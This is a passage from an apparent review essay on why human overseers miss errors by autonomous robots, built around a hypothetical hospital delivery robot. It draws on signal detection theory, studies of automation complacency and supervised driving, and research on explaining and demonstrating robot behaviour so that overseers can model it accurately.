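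$$\frac{1}{75 + 1} \approx 1.3\%$$

If the robot had done what its overseer expected on all 99 correct deliveries, the only surprise would have been the real error. The robot makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the overseer finds them harder to recognise when so much of the robot's correct behaviour also looks like a mistake.

The robot's turn towards the isolation ward would therefore be one of 76 odd turns. Designers of warning systems have long known that people come to ignore alarms that often go off falsely. This commonly happens because an alarm's designers did not account for how rare the real danger is.

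The example assumes that the overseer learns nothing from the 75 harmless oddities. If they work out that the robot has a pass, and this explains 71 of the 75, they are surprised only five times, and one of those surprises is a real error. The more of the robot's odd behaviour the overseer leaves unexplained, the weaker surprise becomes as a warning.

If surprise also fades at the rate Kulkarni and colleagues assumed, the overseer is more likely to miss a real error. The chance that the overseer still reacts to the tenth odd delivery is $0.9^9$, or 39%, and by the fiftieth it is under 1%. If the real error is equally likely to be any of the 76, the overseer has about a 13% chance of reacting to it. This extends the assumption, which Kulkarni and colleagues applied to repetitions of one task. It would hold only if the error looks like earlier oddities, as a turn towards a side door might.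 An error that looks quite different, such as a robot driving in circles, could still startle the overseer the first time.

The overseer also doesn't see every error. At the planner's estimated monitoring rates, they watch about 37% of deliveries, so for every 100 they watch, about 170 go unwatched. If errors are equally common among the unwatched deliveries, one or two more will happen there.

### Missing an error and declining to act on it

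An overseer may let a faulty robot continue for either of two reasons. They may be unable to tell the error from a harmless oddity, or they may have their suspicions and still hold back. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, measures the two separately. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well a person can tell real errors from harmless events. The criterion, written $c$, is how much evidence they require before they act:

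$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

$H$ is the share of real errors the overseer stops, and $F$ is the share of harmless but odd tasks they stop. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher $c$ means a more reluctant overseer. The invented figures below show an overseer early on, and then two ways the overseer could get worse at catching errors.

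| Overseer | Real errors stopped | Harmless oddities stopped | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Less able to tell them apart | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Harmless surprises can produce the more reluctant overseer without any loss of ability or attention. Suppose that missing a real error is ten times as bad as stopping a correct delivery. In the standard version of the theory, the criterion that minimises the overall harm is

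$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{harmless oddities per real error}}{10}\right)$$

With 75 harmless oddities for each error and $d'$ at 2, this gives a criterion of 1, which is the second row of the table. An overseer who sensibly weighs missed errors against needless interruptions will let half of the errors through. If the overseer finds only 4 harmless deliveries odd for each error, the best criterion is −0.46. With the same ability to tell errors from harmless oddities, the overseer then stops 93% of the errors and interrupts fewer correct deliveries, about 1.2 for each real error instead of 1.7.

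So reluctance can be reasonable, and urging such an overseer to be more vigilant would only make them stop more correct deliveries. Fewer unexplained oddities would help more. An inaccurate model of the robot is a different problem, because it lowers $d'$. An overseer who doesn't know which doors the robot may use can't judge whether it is allowed into the isolation ward or through the service door, however willing they are to press the stop button.

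*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that researchers typically estimate sensitivity and criterion from a full count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Many experiments on automation failures give each person a single failure and record whether they caught it. Such an experiment can show that people miss errors, but researchers need further evidence to show why.

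### When people stop looking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first empirical evidence that people who rely on automation become worse at catching its failures. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout four 30-minute sessions for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

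After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. In a version where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

This points to attention as the cause. People could recognise the failures when they had nothing else to do, but when they had other work, they seem to have given less attention to a system whose behaviour had settled into a pattern. The overseer of a trusted robot is in a similar position, because people trust a robot so that they can do other work.

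The experiment provides less evidence about unexplained actions. The routine failed by not reporting a malfunction, so its failures were easy to overlook but not strange. Participants also had no reason to form a detailed picture of how the routine worked. The result supports the claim that overseers will miss errors because they look less often, which would happen even if they understood the robot perfectly.

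Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that experts become complacent as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's recommendations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. One reason it gives is that users overlook cues that would have signalled an error.

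Recent driving research using different methods has also found late reactions. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), people drove repeatedly with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. The reported percentages imply that there were 22 drivers. Of these, 19 intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were breaking the limit, and 8 of the 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Two drivers hit the obstacle. These figures alone don't show that the reliable drives caused the delay, since drivers might react just as late to a failure on their first drive.

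Even a real failure may make people more watchful only briefly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people make three drives in a simulated car that drove itself and left them free to do other things. The automation failed during the third drive. The drivers' trust fell immediately but later recovered completely, and they watched the system more closely only while the failure lasted. This is hard to reconcile with the "first failure effect" described in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, in which the first failure someone experiences strongly shapes how they deal with the system afterwards. People may forget a failure that ends well, as they do harmless oddities.

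### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Making overseers watch a robot doesn't guarantee that they will catch its errors. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The automation could not detect the object, so the driver had to steer or brake.

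The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and, if they looked away, reminded them to watch the road. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers in two of the experiments still crashed while looking at the object.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of those 76 drivers to find when each one first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. They compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the automation to handle the object and drivers who said they had not. The table gives median times, in seconds before the car reached the object.

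| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Began to steer | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Drivers with high trust and those with low trust noticed that something was wrong at about the same time. Many reacted when the object was briefly visible from the top of a hill, 11 seconds before the car reached it. But the high-trust drivers steered significantly later, about 21 metres from the object, compared with 36 metres for the low-trust drivers. About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and roughly half never steered.

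They seem to have been waiting for the car to deal with it. Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had specifically told them it might not handle objects in the lane. In signal detection terms, this looks more like reluctance than poor discrimination. But the reluctance came from a false belief about the car, so drivers might not have been reluctant if they had absorbed better information about it.

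Late noticing probably contributed too. Among the drivers with high trust, those who crashed looked surprised later than those who didn't (p = 0.028), but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold Pipkorn and colleagues had set to allow for multiple tests. Most of the drivers who crashed had also paid relatively little attention to the road in the half hour before.

The evidence linking trust to crashes is limited because drivers rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. Someone who had just driven into a garbage bag might explain it by saying they had trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report an association and don't claim that trust caused the crashes.

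*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) suggests that supervising drivers also respond poorly because what they see no longer guides their hands when the car steers itself. It cites an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than drivers who steered themselves, but controlled the car less steadily once they took over. The same effect may have slowed everyone in the test-track experiments, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between drivers with high and low trust, since both groups had been supervising the same automation.

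A hospital overseer might react like the drivers who crashed. They see the robot heading for the isolation ward, feel that something is wrong, and wait for it to turn aside because it has always resolved problems before. They would usually have more than three seconds to change their mind, which should help. But they would also feel less need to hurry, because the danger to patients on the ward is harder to see than an object in the road.

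In the test-track experiments, the automation worked smoothly until it met an object it couldn't detect. In the flight simulation, it missed some malfunctions but did nothing strange. Together, the results suggest that people look less at automation that behaves consistently and act later when they trust it. Neither set of experiments first exposed people to a long run of strange but correct behaviour, so the argument that harmless surprises weaken the response to real errors rests on the calculations above and on experience with false alarms. An experimenter could test it directly by giving two groups the same number of correct tasks before a real error, making most of those tasks look odd to only one group, and counting how many harmless tasks and real errors each group stops.

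### When an update moves the errors

With experience, many overseers learn where a system tends to go wrong and check it there without waiting for a surprise. An update can make this knowledge out of date.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied people who must judge when to follow an AI system's advice. They found that an update can make the AI more accurate and still make the team perform worse. In an experiment on the CAJA platform, people worked with an AI for many rounds and formed a mental model of its errors. At round 75, an update changed the AI in a way that violated this model, and the team's performance then deteriorated, according to Microsoft's summary of the research, *Creating better AI partners*.

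Suppose an early version of the hospital robot goes to the wrong ward on 20 deliveries in 100, all of them for the top floor. The overseer has noticed this, so she checks every top-floor delivery and catches every error. An update then cuts the errors to 10 in 100, with 4 on top-floor deliveries and 6 on others. The overseer still checks only the top floor, so she catches 4. The robot now makes half as many mistakes, but the number she misses has risen from none to 6.

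The overseer can miss real errors without growing indifferent. They were right until the update and are still paying attention, but now to the wrong place. A mistake on another floor might surprise them if they saw it, but they have good reason not to be watching there.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits users' experience with the old version, which mainly means it adds few errors on cases the old version got right. They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for such errors. According to Microsoft, this can sometimes make an update more compatible without significantly reducing accuracy. When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, the developer has to explain to users how the system has changed.

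The participants decided whether to accept advice rather than overseeing a robot that acted on its own. They also saw the results of their decisions, so they could adjust to the update. An overseer who rarely watches gets less of this feedback, so their old habits might last longer, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Instructions for a robot that exists only in the overseer's mind

An inaccurate model of the robot can keep the overseer from catching errors. It can also cause errors, because people give instructions that suit the robot they imagine.

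Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe how this happens when people instruct a robot through a reward function, a rule that assigns points to what the robot does. They assume the person starts with expectations about which states the robot should reach and which it should avoid. If the person expects the robot to stay out of the service corridor, for example, the expected frequency of its visits there is zero. The person then chooses a reward function that would meet all these expectations if their beliefs about the robot were correct.

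The robot maximizes reward according to its own model. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward function misspecified if any of the robot's best policies would break at least one of the overseer's expectations. A reward function that is correct under the overseer's model can therefore still be misspecified if the robot's model is different.

People are especially likely not to mention things they think the robot can't do. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table, which few people would think to forbid. The hospital overseer may want the robot kept away from the oxygen cylinders in the service corridor, but doesn't say so because they think the door is locked to it. They tell the robot to deliver the supplies as fast as possible, so it follows that instruction and takes the short route past the cylinders.

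In some cases, no reward function can satisfy both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove this with a robot that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the unsafe switch, and any reward that would make it press the safe switch looks wrong to the supervisor.

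The proof depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. In the paper's formal set-up, the robot earns rewards for actions and can't act once it reaches an end state, so the overseer can't reward it for ending up in the safe state. If the overseer could, the robot would press the right switch despite the overseer's confusion. An instruction about results can therefore work despite a false belief that would make an instruction about actions fail, provided the overseer mentions every result that matters.

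*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are of poor quality. The person wanted the good leaves and tells the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it and reach into the cupboard. The robot can't follow these instructions because it can't climb ladders, which the person doesn't know. But if it works out what the plan would have achieved in the person's model, it can still infer that they may want the good leaves and find another way to get them.

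Asking the person whether tea is all they want would fail, according to Mechergui and Sreedharan, because the omission reflects the person's beliefs about the task. Similarly, if the hospital overseer were asked whether the robot should avoid anything, they would not think of a corridor they believed it could not enter.

These papers show that a person's false model of a robot can lead to bad instructions, and that algorithms can recover some of what the person meant. They test those algorithms on computational problems, so they don't measure how often real overseers leave out something important. A robot's unexplained actions would make such omissions more likely if they left the overseer with an outdated idea of what the robot can do. But an overseer who saw the robot in the service corridor even once could add the missing instruction that day.

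### Checking results instead

Perhaps the overseer doesn't need to understand the robot at all. For many tasks, it is sensible to check only the result, such as whether the supplies reached the right ward, without knowing which way the robot went. This takes less time than watching the robot, and an odd but successful route no longer causes false alarms.

Whether it works depends on whether errors show up in the results. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Across these tasks, the agent gave every participant correct code, code with a defect that made the final checks fail, and code with a silent defect that passed them.

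People easily spotted faulty work when the failure was visible, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure and remained highly confident that the work was good. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it, so inattention alone does not explain the misses. To choose a check that would reveal the problem, they needed some idea of how the code might be wrong, which a good mental model of the agent and its work helps provide.

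The researchers planted the agent's defects themselves, some where checks would catch them and some where they wouldn't, so the experiment doesn't show how common silent errors are in practice. Results are also easier to check in programming, since people can run code as often as they like before using it, while many of a robot's actions have effects that can't be undone.

In the hospital, a check on arrivals would catch the robot if it left the supplies in the wrong place. It would miss a robot that cut through the isolation ward and then delivered to the right ward on time, because the harm happened on the way. It would also miss a sealed box with the wrong drug inside, unless someone opened it. If the harm is an infection that appears days later, the robot may repeat the error many times before the check finds it. Until then, the trust-based planner would count each of these deliveries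 as a success.

A better check would record every door the robot opens and compare the record with a list of places it must not enter. It would catch the robot's first visit to the isolation ward, however many strange but harmless turns had come before, and nobody would have to predict a route. But it would not protect the oxygen cylinders, because the overseer writes the list and would leave out the service corridor, believing the robot can't get in.

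## What a robot can tell or show to repair the overseer's model

The robot can correct the overseer's false belief about the service door, which a list of forbidden places can't do, by telling them the missing fact or showing them behaviour that reveals it. A designer can sometimes alter the building instead, so that the robot's best route is also the obvious one. Researchers have worked out the theory of these repairs in detail and tested some of them on people, but they have rarely checked whether an overseer can predict what the robot will do next.

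### Explaining as a search

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed treating an explanation as a set of corrections to the overseer's model. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the full theory. It represents each model as a list of single facts, such as "the robot starts with a pass" or "going through the service door requires a pass". Each correction adds one fact to the overseer's list or removes one. Every correction must bring the list closer to the robot's, so the robot cannot justify its plan with something it believes to be false.

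An explanation turns the overseer's model into an updated model, $\hat{M}$. It is complete if the robot's plan $\pi$ is optimal there:

$$C(\pi, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the updated model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. An overseer who understands a complete explanation should not be able to suggest a better plan.

Telling the overseer every difference always works, but the list may be long. To find the smallest complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the overseer's model and tries single edits, then pairs, then larger sets. It re-solves the planning problem after each attempt to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. With ten differences, there are 1,024 possible sets of edits. On four block-stacking problems of that size, the search took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours.

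### An explanation that a later fact undoes

Suppose there are four things the hospital overseer doesn't know:

1. The robot has a pass for the service door.
2. The door has an alarm, and the robot can go through only if the alarm ignores it.
3. The alarm ignores the robot.
4. Beyond the door, the ramp up to the west ward is too steep for the robot.

Today's delivery doesn't use the ramp. The smallest complete explanation is fact 1 alone, because the pass is enough to make the short route optimal in the overseer's model.

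A week later, a porter mentions the alarm. The overseer now knows facts 1 and 2 but not fact 3, so the short route looks impossible again, even though the earlier explanation and the porter's remark are both true.

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further fact from the robot's model can undo it. Here the smallest monotonic explanation is facts 1 and 3. The algorithm finds it by working backwards from the robot's model to the largest set of facts that the robot could leave out without any combination of them making the plan look wrong if revealed later. The remaining facts form the explanation.

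This problem can arise only when the overseer's model differs from the robot's in at least three ways. If there are only two differences, an overseer who learns one from the robot and the other from a porter then has the robot's own model, in which the plan is optimal. A designer who tests explanations only on very simple examples could therefore miss the problem.

### Why the next plan can still surprise

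The next delivery is for the west ward, and the robot takes the public corridors because it can't climb the ramp. Before any explanation, the overseer would have predicted this route, but for the wrong reason. Once they learn about the pass from a true explanation of an earlier plan, they wrongly expect the robot to use the service door.

The monotonic explanation has the same weakness, because it protects only the plan it explains. The last column of the table assumes that nobody else has told the overseer about the alarm.

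| Facts the robot tells | Does today's route make sense? | Does it still, after the porter mentions the alarm? | Can the overseer predict the west-ward route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All four | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The smallest complete explanation of a robot's plan can leave most of the differences between the robot's model and the overseer's uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues computed such explanations for standard planning problems after deleting facts from the human's model. The explanations mentioned one or two of the ten differences in the rover problems, two or three of ten in the block-stacking problems, and four or five of five in the parcel-delivery problems. The researchers wanted short explanations because they are easier to understand, but an overseer who has to spot an error in a later plan may need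 one of the facts that the earlier explanation left out.

The method leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. An overseer who wrongly thinks the robot ignores door restrictions already finds the short route optimal. The plan needs no justification, so the smallest complete explanation for this overseer is empty. Yet the same overseer would see nothing unusual if the robot went to the isolation ward by mistake.

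A designer who cared about prediction could instead score each fact in an explanation by how many of the coming week's deliveries it would help the overseer predict. The pass would score highly because the robot uses it every day. The ramp's score would depend on how often the west ward needs supplies.

### What the user study measured

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these explanations with maps of a disaster site. In the first of two studies, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. The 10 who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Evidently people can find the smallest complete explanation, but many say more than that unless they have to be brief.

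In the second study, 27 people played the overseer. They saw the robot's route on each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the routes correctly. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

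So people can use a list of corrections to judge the plan in front of them. The study doesn't show that they could predict the robot's next plan, because each explanation was about the route on the screen and every round used a new map. The study also left out monotonic explanations because the researchers considered them more relevant to long-term use.

Participants' requests for explanations only loosely matched their needs. They requested one about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. When it wasn't, the theory predicted that they would ask, but about 40% of the time they didn't. Chakraborti and colleagues saw no clear trend over the rounds, such as people asking less as their trust grew, and blame the limits of human inference. Someone who doesn't notice that a route is odd won't ask about it, so a robot that waits for questions will leave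 some false beliefs uncorrected.

### Guessing what the overseer believes

The search starts from a copy of the overseer's model, but the robot has only an estimate of that model. Sreedharan and colleagues let the robot attach a probability to each fact it isn't sure the overseer believes. With $k$ such facts, the overseer might have any of $2^k$ models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works.

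Suppose the hospital robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the overseer already knows about the alarm. If the overseer does know, telling them only about the pass won't make the short route look possible, so that explanation has a robustness of 0.7. Adding that the robot doesn't set off the alarm raises the robustness to 1, because the explanation then works whether or not the overseer knew about the alarm.

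These are the same two facts as in the monotonic explanation, and for a similar reason. An explanation that stays valid whatever the overseer might learn later also stays valid whatever they might already know without the robot being aware of it. The drawback is that the robot may tell people things they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues' other remedy is for the robot to ask questions first and then explain only what is missing.

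Neither remedy helps when the overseer holds a belief that the robot hasn't listed as a possibility. If the designers never imagined an overseer who thinks the robot ignores door restrictions, the robot won't ask about that belief, and it could calculate a robustness of 1 for an explanation that leaves the belief unchanged.

### Showing the situations that matter most

Facts suit a robot that plans with a list of them. Many robots instead learn a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every situation, and nobody can simply read the facts off a trained neural network. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people what such a robot does in its critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most. A situation $s$ is critical if

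$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the robot's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards. The formula compares the best action's $Q$ value with the average $Q$ value of all $|A|$ available actions. The designer chooses the threshold $t$.

At the entrance to the isolation ward, for example, the hospital robot might assign a value of −5 to carrying on, −6 to waiting, −7 to turning back and −100 to entering the ward. The average is −29.5, so the best action is 24.5 better than a random one. In an ordinary corridor with values of −5, −6, −6 and −7, the difference is only 1. With a threshold of 10, the robot would show the overseer what it does at the ward entrance but not what it does in the corridor.

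Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car along a highway. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps and once per 640, but the second had less training and failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both policies in one of three ways: in ten critical states each, in randomly chosen states, or in a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more ready to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They were also more willing than the others to let either policy drive without taking control.

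This is a better measure for oversight than a trust questionnaire because it tests whether people would intervene with the right robot. But nobody had to predict what either car would do, and the overseer's decision was hypothetical.

The main weakness is that the robot picks the critical states using its own estimates. If it hasn't learned that the isolation ward is off limits, it might value entering at −7 instead of −100. The difference then shrinks to about 1, and the ward drops out of the demonstration. The overseer would have to notice the omission, which seems hard. In a separate experiment with the video game Pong, 72 people saw sets of critical states constructed by the researchers. People's trust in the policy fell sharply when a set showed the wrong action, but did not fall significantly when a set left out an important situation. People who saw the incomplete set did show a weak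 tendency to take control more often.

### Choosing demonstrations that teach

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) chose demonstrations for the more demanding purpose of letting people predict what the robot would do in places they hadn't seen. Their paper, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the idea that people who watch a robot infer its priorities from its behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do.

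In one of their tasks, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud. The viewer knows that these things matter but not how much. When the robot chooses one route over another that the viewer expected, its own route must be worth at least as much:

$$w_{\text{mud}}\,(m^* - m') + w_{\text{step}}\,(n^* - n') \ge 0$$

The weights $w$ are the points for each patch of mud and each step. The robot's route crosses $m^*$ patches in $n^*$ steps, and the expected route crosses $m'$ patches in $n'$ steps.

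In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. The viewer had expected it to go straight through, so $-w_{\text{mud}} + 2w_{\text{step}} \ge 0$. Each step is worth −1, so mud must be worth −2 or less. The viewer might now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The second demonstration therefore shows the robot going straight through mud where a detour would take four extra steps. This gives $w_{\text{mud}} - 4w_{\text{step}} \ge 0$, so mud must be worth at least −4. Together, the two demonstrations put the value of mud between −4 and −2.

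A demonstration teaches something only when it differs from what the viewer expected. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) therefore compared demonstrations chosen to contradict viewers' likely expectations with a standard selection that ignored expectations. Some groups also learned about the features of a task, such as mud and charging stations, a few at a time. The 216 participants watched demonstrations of three tasks, then predicted the robot's best route in six new layouts of each task. The table shows the share of correct routes.

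| Demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy layouts | Hard layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Together | 91% | 39% |
| Standard | Gradually | 88% | 35% |
| Contrary to expectations | Together | 75% | 42% |
| Contrary to expectations | Gradually | 91% | 45% |

Across both ways of introducing features, the contrary demonstrations raised scores on hard layouts from 37% to 44%, a barely significant gain (p = 0.048). They lowered scores on easy layouts from 90% to 83%, entirely because of the group that was shown all the features at once. Overall scores did not differ significantly, and people found the contrary demonstrations more mentally demanding. Surprising examples seem to help with difficult predictions as long as they don't come too quickly, but even the best group got most of the hard layouts wrong.

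*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests to the previous version. The robot keeps many guesses about what the viewer thinks the robot's priorities are, and each demonstration makes some guesses more plausible and others less. Then the robot asks the viewer to predict a route. If the answer is wrong, the robot shows the correct route, adjusts its guesses, and gives another demonstration and test aimed at the misunderstanding. In the user study, this reduced people's regret by 43% compared with a baseline.

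Regret is the difference in reward between the route a person predicts and the route the robot would take. The 43% reduction in regret is the largest gain in prediction among these studies, but it doesn't mean that 43% more predictions were right. An overseer who predicts a route one step too long has a regret of only 1, even if that route runs through a different corridor. For noticing a robot in the wrong place, predicting the right corridor may matter more than predicting the right number of steps.

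Testing the overseer also improves the robot's estimate of what they believe, and explanation by facts starts from that estimate. If a hospital robot asked its overseer to draw tomorrow's route, it would quickly find out whether they knew about the pass.

### Examples that include mistakes

*How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes how Booth, Shah and colleagues applied two theories of how people learn in a review of 35 papers on teaching between humans and robots. One of these, variation theory, holds that people grasp a new concept through repetition, contrast, generalisation and variation. Most demonstrations show a robot doing its job well, and researchers often show it doing the same task many times, which provides little besides repetition. Booth argued that people also need negative examples "to understand what the robot is not".

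The service door illustrates why. In an earlier example, an overseer who had seen the robot use it twice gave a probability of 78% to the robot ignoring restrictions and 19% to it having a pass, or odds of about four to one. Now suppose the robot comes to the isolation ward, which its pass doesn't open, and turns away. If a robot with a pass would do this 90% of the time and one that ignores restrictions only 5% of the time, the odds become

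$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.90}{0.78 \times 0.05} \approx 4.4$$

in favour of the pass. A single contrasting example reverses the overseer's conclusion. It also corrects the false belief that the smallest complete explanation had no reason to mention.

Booth and colleagues drew their recommendations from theory and other people's experiments, and had not yet tested them. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, later tried a related idea on 39 people. All of them watched demonstrations of two simple robots and answered practice questions. One group only predicted routes, and a second also explained its reasoning. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan based the wrong routes on earlier participants' common mistakes.

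The groups did not differ significantly, either straight after the lesson or 24 to 36 hours later, when 30 people returned. People who had only predicted routes did slightly worse on the second test than on the first, while the other two groups did slightly better. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but with 8 to 12 people left in each group, it could easily be chance (p = 0.59 for the change in correct routes).

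The study also tested a narrower idea than Booth's. Participants saw routes that the robot would never take, which teaches people about their own likely misunderstandings. They didn't see the robot fail, for example by getting stuck on the ramp to the west ward. An overseer who must catch faults presumably needs to know what they look like too, and neither source tests this.

Narayan's results give some support to Lee and colleagues' account of how people learn. Of the 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted better than the rest.

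### When the robot's model is the wrong one

So far the robot has been right and the overseer wrong. But suppose a technician cancelled the robot's pass last night and told the overseer, but the robot's model still includes the pass. The robot explains that it will use the service door because it has a pass. If the overseer believes the robot, they replace a true belief with a false one, yet the explanation counts as complete because the plan is now optimal in both models.

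In this case the robot only gets stuck at a door. If it wrongly believed it was allowed into the isolation ward, the same kind of explanation would remove the overseer's surprise, and with it perhaps the last chance to stop the robot. People may not catch such errors, since those who heard a mistaken explanation about a dry riverbed trusted the robot as much as those who heard a correct one. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth" and that a fuller dialogue would let the human correct it.

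Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, designed such a dialogue. It starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. A language model reads what the person says and decides which side is missing a fact. The robot then either updates its own model or tells the person the fact and asks them to repeat it back. The goal is to minimise

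$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

The first term is the distance between what the person expects the robot to do and what it would actually do. The second is the same distance for the robot's expectations of the person. This target suits an overseer better than making one plan look optimal, because it directly rewards accurate predictions.

Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but they report no results. They would measure how many facts separate the person's model from the truth, defined as everything the person and the robot know between them. Both would start with correct but incomplete information, so the experiment would test whether they can pool what they know, but not what happens when one of them is wrong.

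Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that lets a person correct the robot. It runs on a wheelchair with a robotic arm, for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's records, checking in turn whether the robot knows about such objects, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the cup, and whether something is blocking the action. The robot then reports the mismatch. If it says that a drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. If the robot can't see an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

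The system doesn't need a full model of the user, because it can infer what the user believes from the question. But the user has to notice a problem and ask, and a hospital overseer who never watches the service door would have nothing to ask about.

Besch and colleagues operated the real robot themselves. They also ran 40 recorded situations through a simulation three times each and checked the answers. The system was right every time about objects missing from the robot's records, and 79% of the time about what was blocking an action. The second figure rose to 92% when they added a glossary of odd names, such as the product name the robot had on record for a kitchen cabinet. Its suggestions for recovering from a missing object were right 78% of the time. Besch and colleagues measured the quality of the answers but left a study with users for later, so nobody yet knows whether the answers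 improve people's understanding.

Letting the overseer overwrite the robot's model also lets the overseer's errors spread to the robot. An overseer who is sure that the service door is locked might tell the hospital robot so. If the robot deleted the pass from its records, it would take the public corridors from then on, as the overseer expected. The two models would then agree, but both would be wrong about the pass. When the models disagree like this, the robot should check which is right, perhaps by trying the pass on the door, before it accepts either one.

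### Comparing what people meant with what the robot learned

People can also be wrong about how a robot learns, which matters when they have to teach it. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with coloured shapes. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher chose three pieces to show the robot and wrote down what they meant to teach. The robot saw only the pieces, so three blue ones taught it "blue" even if the teacher meant something else.

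A language model compared the teacher's intention with what the robot had learned and calculated a mismatch score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts learned that the teacher intended}}{\text{all concepts learned}}$$

A score of 0 means everything the robot learned was intended. If it learned nothing, the score is 1. One group of 50 teachers got feedback based on this score, a second heard only whether the robot had learned something, and a third got no such feedback.

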